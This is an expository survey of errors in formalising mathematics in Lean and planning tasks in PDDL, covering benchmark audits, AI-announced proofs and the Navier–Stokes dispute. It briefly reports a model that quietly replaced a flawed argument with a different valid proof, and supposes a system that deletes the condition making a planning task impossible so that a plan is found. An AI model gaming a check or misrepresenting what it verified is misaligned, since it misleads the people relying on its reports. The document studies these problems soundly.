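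*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) provides the best evidence on error rates in careful human translation. Its compilers translated 50 theorems from this leading research journal by hand and reviewed the results. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for mistranslations, and checked the models' findings themselves. Eleven of the 50 statements contained mistakes that the human review had missed. The compilers corrected these before publication, and nobody has reported another since.

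The same check also showed that the theorem in each of seven other papers was false as stated because it left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. A word-for-word translation would have been false too, so the translator had to decide what the mathematicians meant.

Some errors in ProverBench are less trivial. Voss (2025), another forum user, discussed an entry whose English statement is that, for every real number α, infinitely many pairs of positive integers p and q satisfy |α − p/q| < 1/q². This is false for α = −2, because the left side is always greater than 2 and the right side is never more than 1. The Lean statement also has a separate error, since it does not require the pairs to be different. Correcting the Lean to match the English would still not have produced a correct theorem.

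### Why audits of the same collection disagree

| Audit | Collection | Share with errors | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poiroux and colleagues | ProofNet, Lean 4 ports | 31.8% | The researchers, by hand |
| Chen and colleagues | ProofNet | 38.5% | Expert annotators |
| *Ground False* | ProofNet | 56% | Lean checks, a model judge and human review |
| Chen and colleagues | miniF2F | 16.4% | Expert annotators |
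| Ospanov and colleagues | miniF2F | About 40% | Lean experts |

Some of the spread in error rates may arise because the teams checked different versions of ProofNet. It exists in Lean 3, in more than one Lean 4 port and in corrected form, and some versions have 367 statements while others have 371. The change from Lean 3 to Lean 4 probably matters little, because Poiroux and colleagues describe the ports as direct translations with minimal changes. An audit of a corrected version, however, should find far fewer errors.

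Strictness matters more. Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Fyan*, rechecked 300 statements from ConsistencyCheck, half of which the experts had approved and half of which they had rejected. Zhao's team accepted a Lean statement only if it restated the English, apart from differences that a reader can see through at a glance. All 150 rejections stood, but 56 of the 150 approvals did not:

| Reason for overturning the approval | Statements |
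|---|---|
| Equivalent to the English, but only by an argument | 36 |
| Depends on a reading or an assumption that the English doesn't contain | 12 |
| Not equivalent to the English | 8 |

The eight in the last row are errors by any standard. One of them, which the experts had approved, formalizes an exercise about two permutations that never move the same element. The Lean version requires every element to be moved by exactly one of the two. This contradicts the exercise's other assumption, that applying both permutations changes nothing, so the theorem is vacuous.

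Whether the other 48 count as errors depends on what the audit is for. One exercise is to show that every normal operator on a complex inner-product space has a square root. The Lean version adds the assumption that the space is finite-dimensional. The experts accepted this because the textbook assumes it throughout, but Zhao and colleagues rejected it because the exercise doesn't mention it. They argue that an audit that accepts statements that are equivalent "by an argument" has to limit the argument's length, and any limit would be arbitrary. Their standard is sensible for a library in which later proofs build on each statement, but it is too harsh for measuring how often mathematicians get a translation wrong, because it counts a book's own conventions as errors.

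These results allow a rough estimate of how much strictness alone can change the share of ProofNet statements judged unfaithful. Chen and colleagues approved 61.5% of the statements. If 8 in every 150 approvals are real errors, the unfaithful share rises from 38.5% to about 42%. If all 56 count as errors, it rises to about 61%. *Ground False* reports 56%, which lies between the two. The estimate is crude because the 150 approvals came from both ProofNet and miniF2F, whose error rates differ.

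Strictness can't explain everything, because it doesn't affect whether a Lean statement is false. *Ground False* counts 104 false statements, whereas Poiroux and colleagues found only 118 errors of all kinds. If the two teams read much the same text, Poiroux and colleagues either missed many false statements or accepted most of the 100 that *Ground False* lists as true but unfaithful. Both are plausible. Poiroux had warned in the forum post that a non-expert in Lean might overlook errors or introduce new ones.

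Audits also differ in which items they cover. Poiroux and colleagues published another set, ProofNetVerif, with 3,752 pairs of a reference and a machine translation, and people labeled each translation as faithful or not. *SemantEq* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing Lean statements, reports a review that changed 102 of these labels, all from "equivalent" to "not equivalent". These changes are not strong evidence that human reviewers are too lenient, because the review covered only pairs labeled "equivalent" and so could not have changed any label in the other direction. The review also tested whether each translation was equivalent to the reference, so a faithful translation would fail if the reference was wrong.

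The gap between 16.4% and 40% for miniF2F has a similar explanation. Ospanov and colleagues compared many entries with the original competition problem as well as the collection's English text, and they marked statements, such as the one about the two intersection points, as simplified when other reviewers would have accepted them.

### How faulty statements change scores

False statements lower a prover's score. If 104 of 367 statements are false, even a perfect prover can't get above 72%. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested this on 20 statements they could show to be faulty. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B proved none of them. After the statements were corrected, DeepSeek proved three and Kimina proved two. In the discussion of Poiroux's post, Jason Rute suggested simply letting provers either prove or disprove each statement. Provers could then be scored fairly on false statements,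 though these still wouldn't be the intended problems.

Weakened statements in a benchmark raise provers' scores. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues replaced ProofNet's weakened statements with the corrected ones from ProofNet#, the provers they tested solved fewer problems.

Both effects occur together in miniF2F, and Ospanov and colleagues published enough detail to separate them. These are the results of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on the 244 test problems, with 32 attempts at each:

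| Group of problems | Number | Proved in the original | Proved in miniF2F-v2s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprovable in the original | 13 | 0 | 5 |
| Simplified in the original | 40 | 36 | 29 |
| Excessively simplified in the original | 45 | 37 | 27 |
| All test problems | 244 | 73.4% | 68.1% |

After the corrections, the prover gained 5 proofs and lost 17, a net loss of 12. That accounts for nearly all of the drop in its overall score, which corresponds to about 13 problems. The small difference between the two percentages understates the effect of the errors, which changed the result for 22 problems.

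Other provers' scores fell more. Goedel-V2 dropped from 82.0% to 74.2%, a loss of about 19 problems, but the three groups account for a net loss of only 2. The rest must come from other changes to the statements or from ordinary variation between runs. The excessively simplified problems had an even larger effect on the validation half of miniF2F, where DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved 29 of 36 in their original form and 17 after correction.

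Unfaithful references also distort translators' scores. When a program compares a translation with an unfaithful reference, a correct translation fails and a translation with the same mistake passes. Poiroux warned that this favors models whose mistakes resemble those of the people who wrote the references. It also makes good and bad translators look more alike. Suppose that one translator is right 80% of the time and another 60%, and that 56% of the references are useless. If correct translations match only the good references, the two score about 35% and 26%, so a gap of 20 points shrinks to about 9. *Ground False* describes both how bad references cap scores and how a translation can pass by happening to share a reference's mistake.

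### From an English problem to a proof

A prover that starts from a ready-made Lean statement skips the step where most of these errors arise. Ospanov and colleagues therefore also tested the complete task, in which a translator turns the English problem into a Lean statement and a prover tries to prove it. The translators had up to 128 attempts per problem and the provers up to 32.

The study used two scoring rules. The lenient rule counts every proof that Lean accepts, even if the translated statement is much easier than the original problem. The "Olympiad" rule gives no credit for proving a much easier statement, as in a real competition. The table gives the results for the test problems. The models date from 2025 and newer ones are much stronger, so the differences between columns are more informative than the scores.

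| Translator and prover | Original, lenient | Original, Olympiad | v2s, Olympiad | v2c, Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herald with Goedel-V2-7B | 54.1% | 36.9% | 50.0% | 44.7% |
| Kimina with Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 60.2% | 35.2% | 58.6% | 52.0% |
| Kimina with DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 69.7% | 40.2% | 60.2% | 52.5% |
| Kimina with Goedel-V2-7B | 77.5% | 49.2% | 69.7% | 61.5% |

The paper's abstract gives the best score on the original miniF2F as about 36% in one sentence and 40% in another, but the best score in the table under the Olympiad rule is 49.2%, for Kimina's translator with Goedel-V2-7B. The abstract then contrasts the 40% with 70% on the corrected version. The 40% matches Kimina's translator with DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, and the 70% matches the same translator with Goedel-V2-7B, so the comparison changes the prover as well as the problems. With either prover used on both versions,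 the score rises by about 20 points, not 30.

On the original problems, the best pair scores 28 points lower under the Olympiad rule than under the lenient one. Mistranslation can explain only a third of this gap, because human reviewers accepted 90.6% of Kimina's translations of the same problems. The rest may come from miniF2F's English text, which sometimes left out conditions or simplified the competition problem before any model read it. The reviewers may also have applied a stricter standard to finished proofs than to translations. The results on miniF2F-v2s favor the English text as the explanation. The models in this test see only the English, not the collection's own Lean statements, and with corrected English the gap between the two rules shrinks to less than 5 points.

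The study also compared human reviewers with an automated judge that relied on back-translation. On the original test problems, the two disagreed in both directions:

| Translator | Attempts per problem | Accepted by the automated judge | Accepted by human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | 128 | 97.5% | 62.7% |
| Herald | 1 | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| Kimina | 128 | 98.4% | 90.6% |
| Kimina | 1 | 58.6% | 88.1% |

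The first row is the most striking because researchers had described Herald as nearly perfect on miniF2F, based on a score of about 97%. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that the judge hallucinates more when it has more translations to assess, but the number of attempts alone may explain the pattern. Scores with many attempts normally credit a problem as soon as one attempt passes, so the judge had up to 128 chances to wrongly accept a translation. A judge that wrongly accepted only 3% of bad translations, independently each time, would accept at least one of 128 bad ones 98% of the time. The human reviewers read only the first translation that compiled. The 35-point gap therefore overstates how often the judge is wrong about a single translation, and with one attempt per problem the judge was stricter than the reviewers. Still, publications reported figures like 97.5%, while reviewers who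 knew Lean rejected the first compiling translation for more than a third of Herald's problems.

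## AI-written proofs and the theorems they are said to prove

A wrong formal statement in a benchmark distorts a score, but when a company announces that its AI system has proved a new theorem, a wrong formal statement can mean that nobody has proved the theorem yet. Such announcements often come with a paper for people to read and a Lean proof for a computer to check. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) gives OpenAI's account of how it produced ten results in August 2026. An internal model found the arguments, people wrote them up with the model's help, and the model then translated the results into Lean. The Lean code can differ from the paper in the statement of the theorem or in the argument for it, and the consequences of the two are very different.

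### A different theorem or a different proof

Lean's kernel checks the proof of the Lean statement, which may differ from the announced theorem. If the Lean statement doesn't imply the announced theorem, only the written argument supports the theorem.

If the Lean statement correctly expresses the announced theorem but the Lean proof uses a different argument from the paper's, the Lean proof still establishes the theorem. The paper's argument remains unchecked and may be wrong.

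In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 this product is −1 and the expression is 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model instead returned a valid proof based on the correct factorization, (x + 1)(x − 1)². Lean verified the theorem, but a student who took this as confirmation of the original argument would be mistaken.

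Differences between a Lean statement and the paper's aren't always obvious. *EconCSLib* (2026), which describes a Lean library for research in economics and computation, reports that most errors in developing the library arose in matching Lean statements to papers. In one kind of error, the Lean theorem assumes a claim it was supposed to prove. Its conclusion looks right, but the proof shows only that the result holds if that claim does.

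A Lean proof often has to differ from the argument on paper, because a paper can cite known results that the Lean version must prove if Mathlib lacks them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an AI-written solution to a problem about distances between points in the plane. The proof took 18 pages on paper and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on one deep theorem that nobody had yet formalized.

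### Erdős problem 124

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Problem 124 is about sums of powers. Choose some whole numbers d₁, …, dᵣ, each at least 3, with

$$\frac{1}{d_1-1}+\dots+\frac{1}{d_r-1}\;\geq\;1.$$

The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The list of all their powers, including a 1 for each number, begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49. The problem is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of entries from this list, with each entry used at most once.

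In late 2025, Boris Alexeev gave the Lean version from *Formal Conjectures* to Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, and Aristotle proved it. Alexeev described this in a guest post on the Xena blog that December. The Lean version included an unintended assumption that the fractions add up to exactly 1, whereas in the English version they add up to at least 1. Aristotle's proof never used this assumption, and Alexeev also supplied a proof of the corrected statement.

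The larger discrepancy was in the English statement of the problem. Erdős and three colleagues had published a harder version in 1996, in which the sums may not use the 1s, or more generally any power whose exponent is below a given minimum, and the chosen numbers must have no common factor. Erdős left out these conditions when he later restated the problem, and the Lean statement followed the easier version. Mathematicians noticed the difference only after Aristotle's proof turned out to be surprisingly simple.

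The easier version has a short proof. With the list in increasing order, let x be any entry. Each chosen number d contributes 1, d, …, dᵐ⁻¹ to the entries before x, for some m, and these add up to (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1). Since the next power, dᵐ, is at least x, this total is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding the totals for all the chosen numbers gives at least x − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) are assumed to add up to at least 1. Each entry is therefore at most 1 more than the sum of all earlier entries, so the sums never skip a whole number. Without the 1s, the argument fails at the start, since no sum of distinct numbers from 3, 4 and 7 equals 5 or 6.

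Aristotle answered the question on the website but not the harder one from 1996. Comparing the Lean statement with the website's English could have revealed the wrong equals sign, but not the missing conditions. Finding those required knowing the problem's history or wondering why the proof was so easy.

### Checking statements that nobody has proved

If a theorem already has a proof on paper, formalizing that proof is a good test of the Lean statement, because most mistakes in the statement will cause problems at some step of the proof. Open problems can't be tested this way because they have no known proof. *Formal Conjectures* now contains 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open problems.

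Reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics read each contribution before the project accepts it. Contributors write most new statements with AI tools, and reviewers use language models to compare those statements with the source. The project also relies heavily on tests, and more than a third of its statements are simple facts that check or support a definition.

Two of the errors that the project has fixed show why such tests are useful. One definition was meant to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, but it also required the coefficients above the polynomial's degree to be odd. Those are all 0, so no polynomial satisfied the definition. Another described groups of "polynomial growth" by requiring the number of elements within n steps of the identity to be at most C·nᵈ for every natural number n. At n = 0 there is one element, the identity, but C·0ᵈ is 0 unless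 d is 0, so the definition excluded every infinite group. A one-line test that the integers have polynomial growth would have exposed the mistake.

*Formal Conjectures* classifies the 291 faulty statements that the project has fixed:

| Cause | Statements fixed |
|---|---|
| Wrong quantifier, wrong connective or missing assumption | 140 |
| Misunderstanding of Lean's types or operations | 103 |
| Misplaced parentheses and similar slips | 9 |
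| Convention that the source left unstated | 23 |
| Source misreported the problem | 15 |
| Mathematical error in the source | 1 |

About 13% of the errors began in the English statements, as the larger gap in problem 124 did. Some of the corrections have gone back to the sources. For example, attempts to formalize Erdős problem 978 showed that the English version needed several more assumptions.

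These checks miss some errors. An audit of 100 statements from outside the open problems found at least 14 that were unfaithful. Seven of these were still valid problems of at least the same difficulty, four were impossible to prove and three were weaker than intended. Half of the 100 were tests, supporting facts or textbook results, most of which had proofs in the repository, so the error rate among open problems may be higher.

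Writing a statement in advance also prevents anyone from adapting it to suit a particular proof. After mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution to the Hopf problem, two famous questions in algebra and geometry, formal proofs of the statements already in *Formal Conjectures* confirmed both results.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a benchmark from the research organization Epoch AI in which an AI system must prove or disprove 68 open conjectures in Lean. Fifty of the statements come from *Formal Conjectures*. Epoch AI had a machine translate the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each of them. When it launched the benchmark, Epoch AI said that its staff were not Lean experts, that these 18 might contain errors, and that it was seeking more expert reviews. Comparator prevents an AI system from changing the problem, but it can't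 correct a statement that was wrong from the start.

The choice of statement matters too. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI agent resolved nine Lean statements about seven Erdős problems, but only four of the problems were clearly settled. In one of the others, "density" could mean three things. The agent disproved the claim under one reading and proved it under another, while the third remains open. For the new benchmark, when a problem was ambiguous, Bloom chose the reading that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest.

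GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures in the official run and 5 across all of Epoch AI's attempts. Bloom then wrote an informal account of each solution. Writing these accounts is a useful extra check, because a solution that exploited a mistake in the statement would probably look strange to someone trying to explain it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), AI systems and people had solved 17 of the problems by late October 2026, with many of the solutions coming from a single OpenAI release.

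### OpenAI's 722 papers

OpenAI published that release on October 6, 2026. It contained 722 papers that, by OpenAI's count, fully or partly solved 372 open problems. OpenAI said its models had spent an average of three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026).

Lean code accompanied 290 of the results. Kevin Buzzard reported on Xena that in about 38 of these (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for example, claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard still considers impressive. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, believes the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same problem.

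OpenAI said only that the code went with the papers, not that it proved these main theorems, but a reader who saw "comes with a Lean proof" could easily have assumed that it did. Buzzard suspects that OpenAI published before some of the formalizations were finished.

The code for the other 250 or so might state the right theorem, but as of mid-November nobody had checked this systematically. Buzzard had no reason to expect failures. Most of the papers have no Lean code, and OpenAI has retracted three of these because of a sign error.

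Some of this checking can be automated. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents LeanTrail, a tool that takes a paper's definitions, lemmas and theorems as its checklist and looks for each of them in the Lean code. It checks separately whether the code contains a matching statement and whether that statement has a complete proof. Such a checklist would immediately show that a main theorem was missing. Another effort, HumanLean, flags mismatches in AI-written proofs. Cole (2026), in *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update*, reports that a test on nine papers found no errors. Nine papers are too few to rule out a serious problem, because even if one paper in five had an error, a random sample of nine would contain none about 13% of the time.

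Meta made a stronger claim than OpenAI in the spring of 2026, when it said that its AI system had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. It reported that 56% of the target statements in one book were formalized, but Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who went through these formalizations and could not find one without a fatal error. Meta had mainly used other AI models to check that the translations were faithful.

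### How much a reader has to check

Even a reader who knows Lean may need a long time to confirm a statement. The formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, for example, relies on more than 10,000 lines of extra definitions. The company Axiom has also announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The file that states the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated Lean code. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 of those lines contain definitions that affect the theorem's meaning, and he has not met anyone who claims to have checked them all.

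He considers the proof itself the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right. This reasoning rules out some mistakes better than others. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on a certain list, which includes 26 exceptional groups. If the code defined one of these incorrectly, the real group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and Lean could not have accepted a proof. But a definition loose enough to fit other groups as well as the real one would make the theorem weaker and easier to prove.

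The Riemann hypothesis is much easier to check, because Mathlib already contains the definitions. Its statement in the library is short:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, every complex number at which the zeta function is zero has real part 1/2, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on. The code also excludes s = 1, where the zeta function is undefined in ordinary mathematics but Lean's version must return a value. Mathlib also uses its zeta function to prove familiar facts, such as ζ(2) = π²/6, so someone would probably have noticed a serious mistake in the definition.

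In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *ProofVMM* (2026), a guide to auditing Lean proofs, cites a joint statement on its verification by the Mathlib Initiative and the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, and an independent check that replayed the proof through the kernel and audited the statement. The proof's length doesn't affect the statement audit. If the final theorem is Mathlib's `RiemannHypothesis`, which comparator can confirm automatically, a reader needs to understand only the few lines above and the definition of the zeta function.

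Most projects fall between these extremes. *Lean Atlas* (2026) describes a tool that removes everything used only inside proofs and leaves the definitions that could change the meaning of the chosen theorems. This reduced the material for human review by 99% in a project on the prime number theorem, but by only 27% in a project on XMSS, a digital signature scheme, because most of the XMSS code was definitions. A readable formal statement therefore helps most when the result is hard to prove but easy to state.

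### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time. The official description lists four possible answers, labeled A to D, and a proof of any one counts as a solution. OpenAI proved C and D, in which an external force acts on the fluid and a breakdown occurs. According to *Formal Conjectures*, OpenAI's Lean theorem is the same statement that was already in the collection, with changes only to technical details such as notation and imports.

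Bastounis and colleagues nevertheless argue that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to OpenAI's written proof, and so doesn't show that the written argument is correct. They give two detailed examples. They don't dispute the theorem, and they explicitly make no claim about whether the written proof is correct.

In one step, the paper solves an equation for an unknown function, written N⁻¹F, and limits the size of its derivatives in terms of those of a known function F. The paper and the Lean code give different limits:

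$$\text{Paper: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{m} \leq C_m\|F\|_{m+4} \qquad\quad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{m} \leq K_m\|F\|_{m+5}$$

Here ‖·‖ₘ measures the largest value of a function and its derivatives up to order m, and Cₘ and Kₘ are constants. The Lean version is weaker because it requires a bound on one more derivative of F.

The discrepancy is real, but the paper's limit is correct. Both arguments break F into waves, each with a pair of whole numbers k as its frequency. Solving the equation can enlarge a wave by a factor of about |k|, and taking m derivatives enlarges it by |k|ᵐ. Control over m + 4 derivatives of F contributes a factor of 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴. Together these give a factor of about 1/|k|³, and the sum of these factors over all pairs other than (0, 0) is finite, which is enough to prove the paper's limit. The Lean proof uses a slightly looser version of the same method and gets a weaker limit,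 which is still strong enough for the rest of the proof.

In the other example, the Lean version departs further from the paper. The paper bounds a quantity involving pressure using the size of the difference between two flows, while the Lean version also uses how quickly that difference changes from place to place. The two proofs rely on different inequalities, and neither bound can simply replace the other. Lean has therefore checked an alternative to this part of the paper, and a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's version would need to check it separately.

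Two examples show that the Lean proof isn't a line-by-line translation of the paper, but they don't show how much of the paper's overall argument it follows. OpenAI described its code as formalizing "the results presented in" its papers, which could mean the main theorems or every lemma. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that AI-written papers need ordinary peer review even when Lean has verified the theorem. That is reasonable advice for anyone who wants to understand or build on the argument, though someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean proof.

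### Can a machine always translate faithfully?

Bastounis and colleagues also make a much broader claim, that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem". Their argument starts with an imaginary textbook. For a given polynomial p with whole-number coefficients, the book defines N as the smallest natural number n for which

$$p(n, x_1, \dots, x_k) = 0$$

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. It then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

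The identity is trivial, but it makes sense only if N exists. N does not exist for the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 always give a solution. A careless Lean translation still compiles, because Lean again supplies a value where ordinary mathematics has none. Its function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so the code sets N to 0 and r to 1.

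Bastounis and colleagues prove that when k is 9 or more, no program can decide for every polynomial whether N exists, even with an oracle for the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. More complicated definitions of the same kind make the problem harder without limit.

The proof is sound, but the conclusion about translation depends on two strong assumptions. First, the translator must give a final answer for every statement in an infinite family, either a faithful translation or a verdict that none exists. The theorem does not apply to a translator that may say "I don't know" or ask the author. Second, the translator must decide whether N exists before writing anything. It could instead write "if N exists, then the identity holds", which shows readers the hidden assumption without settling it. No program could determine in every case whether such a statement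 was vacuous.

The same limit applies to people who translate by following any fixed procedure. It doesn't imply anything about how often translators go wrong on ordinary theorems, just as the halting problem doesn't stop programmers from proving that particular programs finish. The theorem rules out a translator that always answers and is never wrong, but observed error rates are a better guide to how far to trust a real one.

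### DeMillo and Lipton's objection

In 1979, before Lean existed, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis raised a more general objection when they argued against the formal verification of programs. They reasoned that what people want from a program is informal and the program is formal, so the step between them must be informal too, and no proof can cover it. They also argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticizing and reusing it.

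In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply this view to OpenAI's 722 papers, which they call "industrial pollution of the mathematical ecosystem". They name three fatal weaknesses of automated proof: specification, regress and utility. They worry that large numbers of unread papers will exhaust the attention of the people who could judge them.

Buzzard agrees that people have to compare the Lean statement with the paper, and he puts this first among the questions to ask about AI-generated Lean code. He disagrees about how much this undermines the result, writing that the comparison is typically, though not always, easy for someone who knows Lean. Lean's design partly addresses regress, the worry that the checker itself needs checking. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, designed it so that anyone can export a proof and run it through a checker that someone else has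 written, though this doesn't help if the statement is wrong.

In the past year, people found the missing conditions in problem 124 and the missing main theorems in OpenAI's release by reading and thinking, as DeMillo and Lipton would have predicted in 1979. But the same cases count against the idea that formal proof is a dead end. Formal proof still requires an informal step, but often a much smaller one, as with the Riemann hypothesis. The objection is stronger for results like the classification of finite simple groups, where the definitions alone are longer than most people will read.

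The argument about utility doesn't depend on mistranslation. In *Human skepticism and formal verification*, Benjamin Friedman says he believes theorems verified in Lean, but that this belief is basically an appeal to authority until he has studied the proof himself. Similarly, Adamczewski and Bloom are confident that GPT-6 Astra's proofs for the five Erdős problems it solved are correct, but they say mathematicians have not yet properly digested them.

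## Planning tasks translated into PDDL

Mistranslating a planning task can do more direct damage than mistranslating a theorem, which can leave people believing something that nobody has proved, because a robot or a delivery company may carry out the resulting plan.

### The domain file and the problem file

A PDDL task consists of a domain file and a problem file. The domain file defines the possible facts and actions, and the problem file lists the objects, the starting situation and the goal. The same domain file can be used with many problem files. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) explains the two parts with an example about trucks and packages.

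Suppose a truck has to take two parcels from a depot to a shop but can hold only one parcel at a time. The domain file needs actions for loading, driving and unloading. Loading looks like this:

```lisp
(:action load
  :parameters (?p ?place)
  :precondition (and (parcel-at ?p ?place)
                     (truck-at ?place) (truck-empty))
  :effect (and (in-truck ?p) (not (parcel-at ?p ?place))
               (not (truck-empty))))
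```

The names with question marks stand for any parcel and any place. The preconditions are the facts that must hold before the action, and the effects are the changes it makes. Loading requires an empty truck and makes it no longer empty, so the truck can carry only one parcel at a time. Unloading makes the truck empty again.

The main part of the problem file is:

```lisp
(:objects parcel1 parcel2 depot shop)
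(:init (truck-at depot) (truck-empty)
       (parcel-at parcel1 depot) (parcel-at parcel2 depot))
(:goal (and (parcel-at parcel1 shop) (parcel-at parcel2 shop)))
```

A planner given both files finds a seven-step plan: load the first parcel, drive to the shop, unload the parcel, drive back, load the second parcel, drive to the shop, and unload the second parcel.

Now suppose a language model writes the files and leaves `(truck-empty)` out of the preconditions for loading. The planner returns a plan with only five steps: load both parcels, drive to the shop and unload both. VAL, a widely used plan validator, goes through the steps in order and checks that each action's preconditions hold and that the final state satisfies the goal. But it checks the plan against the same faulty files, so it accepts the plan even though the second parcel won't fit in the truck.

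Researchers who test translators usually have a correct version of the files and can check the plan against it instead. VAL would then reject the plan at the second step. Users who need the translation can't run this check because they have no correct version.

### Which mistakes block a plan and which allow a wrong one

Small changes to the parcel files have very different results:

| Mistake | What the planner returns |
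|---|---|
| Loading doesn't require an empty truck | Five steps that overload the truck |
| Driving doesn't remove the truck from its old location | Five steps in which the truck is in two places at once |
| The start puts the second parcel at the shop | Three steps that leave the second parcel at the depot |
| The goal omits the second parcel | Three steps that deliver only one parcel |
| The two places in the driving action are swapped | Seven steps with every drive in the wrong direction |
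| Unloading doesn't make the truck empty again | No plan |
| The start omits `(truck-empty)` | No plan |

Most of these results follow from the fact that preconditions and goals in basic PDDL can only require facts to be true. If a translation drops a precondition or part of the goal, leaves out that an action makes a fact false, or adds an untrue fact to the start, every plan that solves the correctly translated problem also solves the faulty one. The planner can still find a plan, but it may find a shorter one that fails in reality. This is the planning counterpart of a weakened theorem. Mistakes in the other direction, such as an extra precondition or a missing starting fact, rule plans out. The user gets no plan if none is left, and otherwise may get a needlessly slow one.

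Studies have found both kinds of mistake. In *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, Huang and Zhang (2024) examined samples of 20 failures from models that wrote both files for standard planning problems. Open-weight models often made syntax errors, such as writing `preconditions` for `precondition`. When their files produced a wrong plan, the most common cause was two swapped parameters in the preconditions of `stack`, the action that puts one block on another. GPT-4o made most of its mistakes in the problem file, usually by getting facts about the start or the goal wrong, even though this file looks easier to write.

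A common mistake in the domain file was in `unstack`, the action that lifts the top block off a pile. The model left out the effect that makes the block underneath "clear", meaning that nothing is on top of it. Huang and Zhang note that omitting "clear" can lead to no plan or to a wrong one. The planner can't move a free block if "clear" is missing from the effects or starting facts, and it can pull a block out of the middle of a pile if "clear" is missing from the preconditions.

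Correct syntax does little to prevent errors of meaning. Kagitha, Zhu and Zhang (2025), in *Addressing the Challenges of Planning Language Generation*, restricted a model's output to text that PDDL's grammar allows. This removed all syntax errors, but 98% of the resulting files still had errors of meaning. Using error messages to revise a larger set of attempts worked better and as much as doubled another model's accuracy. The errors of meaning it repaired were mostly missing parameters and wrong preconditions or effects. However, some of the error messages came from a validator that apparently used the correct files, which an ordinary user wouldn't have.

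When a planner reports that no plan exists, either the translation is wrong or the task is impossible. Planners have an advantage on impossible tasks because they can often prove that no plan exists. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026), four language models working without a planner recognized fewer than 10% of impossible tasks. But a system that keeps revising its PDDL files until the planner finds a plan could lose this advantage by deleting the condition that makes the task impossible.

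### How Planetarium compares two problem files

Many different problem files can describe the same task, so a word-by-word comparison would reject good translations. Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, devised an equivalence check that compares a model's problem file with a reference. Suppose that a model names the two parcels `a` and `b` and adds `(truck-empty)` to the goal. The check then works as follows:

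1. It turns the start and the goal of each file into graphs. Each object and each fact becomes a point, and lines connect every fact to its objects. Labels record the type of fact, the order of the objects and whether the fact belongs to the start or the goal.
2. It looks for a quick answer. The files are not equivalent if they have different numbers of objects or if their starts don't match. They are equivalent if the complete graphs already match. Here the extra goal fact prevents a quick answer.
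3. It fills in what each goal implies, by adding every fact that must be true whenever the goal is reached from the given start. If both parcels are at the shop, neither is in the truck, so the truck must be empty. The check adds `(truck-empty)` to the reference goal, and the two goals now agree.
4. It joins the start and goal graphs of each file and looks for a one-to-one matching of objects that preserves all the lines and labels. Pairing `a` with `parcel1`, `b` with `parcel2` and each place with itself works, so the files are equivalent.

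Step 3 adds only facts that the goal implies. The truck may end up at the shop or return to the depot, so the check would treat a file with `(truck-at shop)` in the goal as a different task, even though the same seven steps solve both. For a request like "make a tower of three blocks", where any three will do, the check matches the initial states and the goals separately.

Zuo and colleagues prove that the check always gives the right answer under their definition of equivalence. That definition ignores names, so a file that swaps "depot" and "shop" throughout still counts as equivalent. Pairing each place with the other gives a perfect match, even though the parcels go in the wrong direction.

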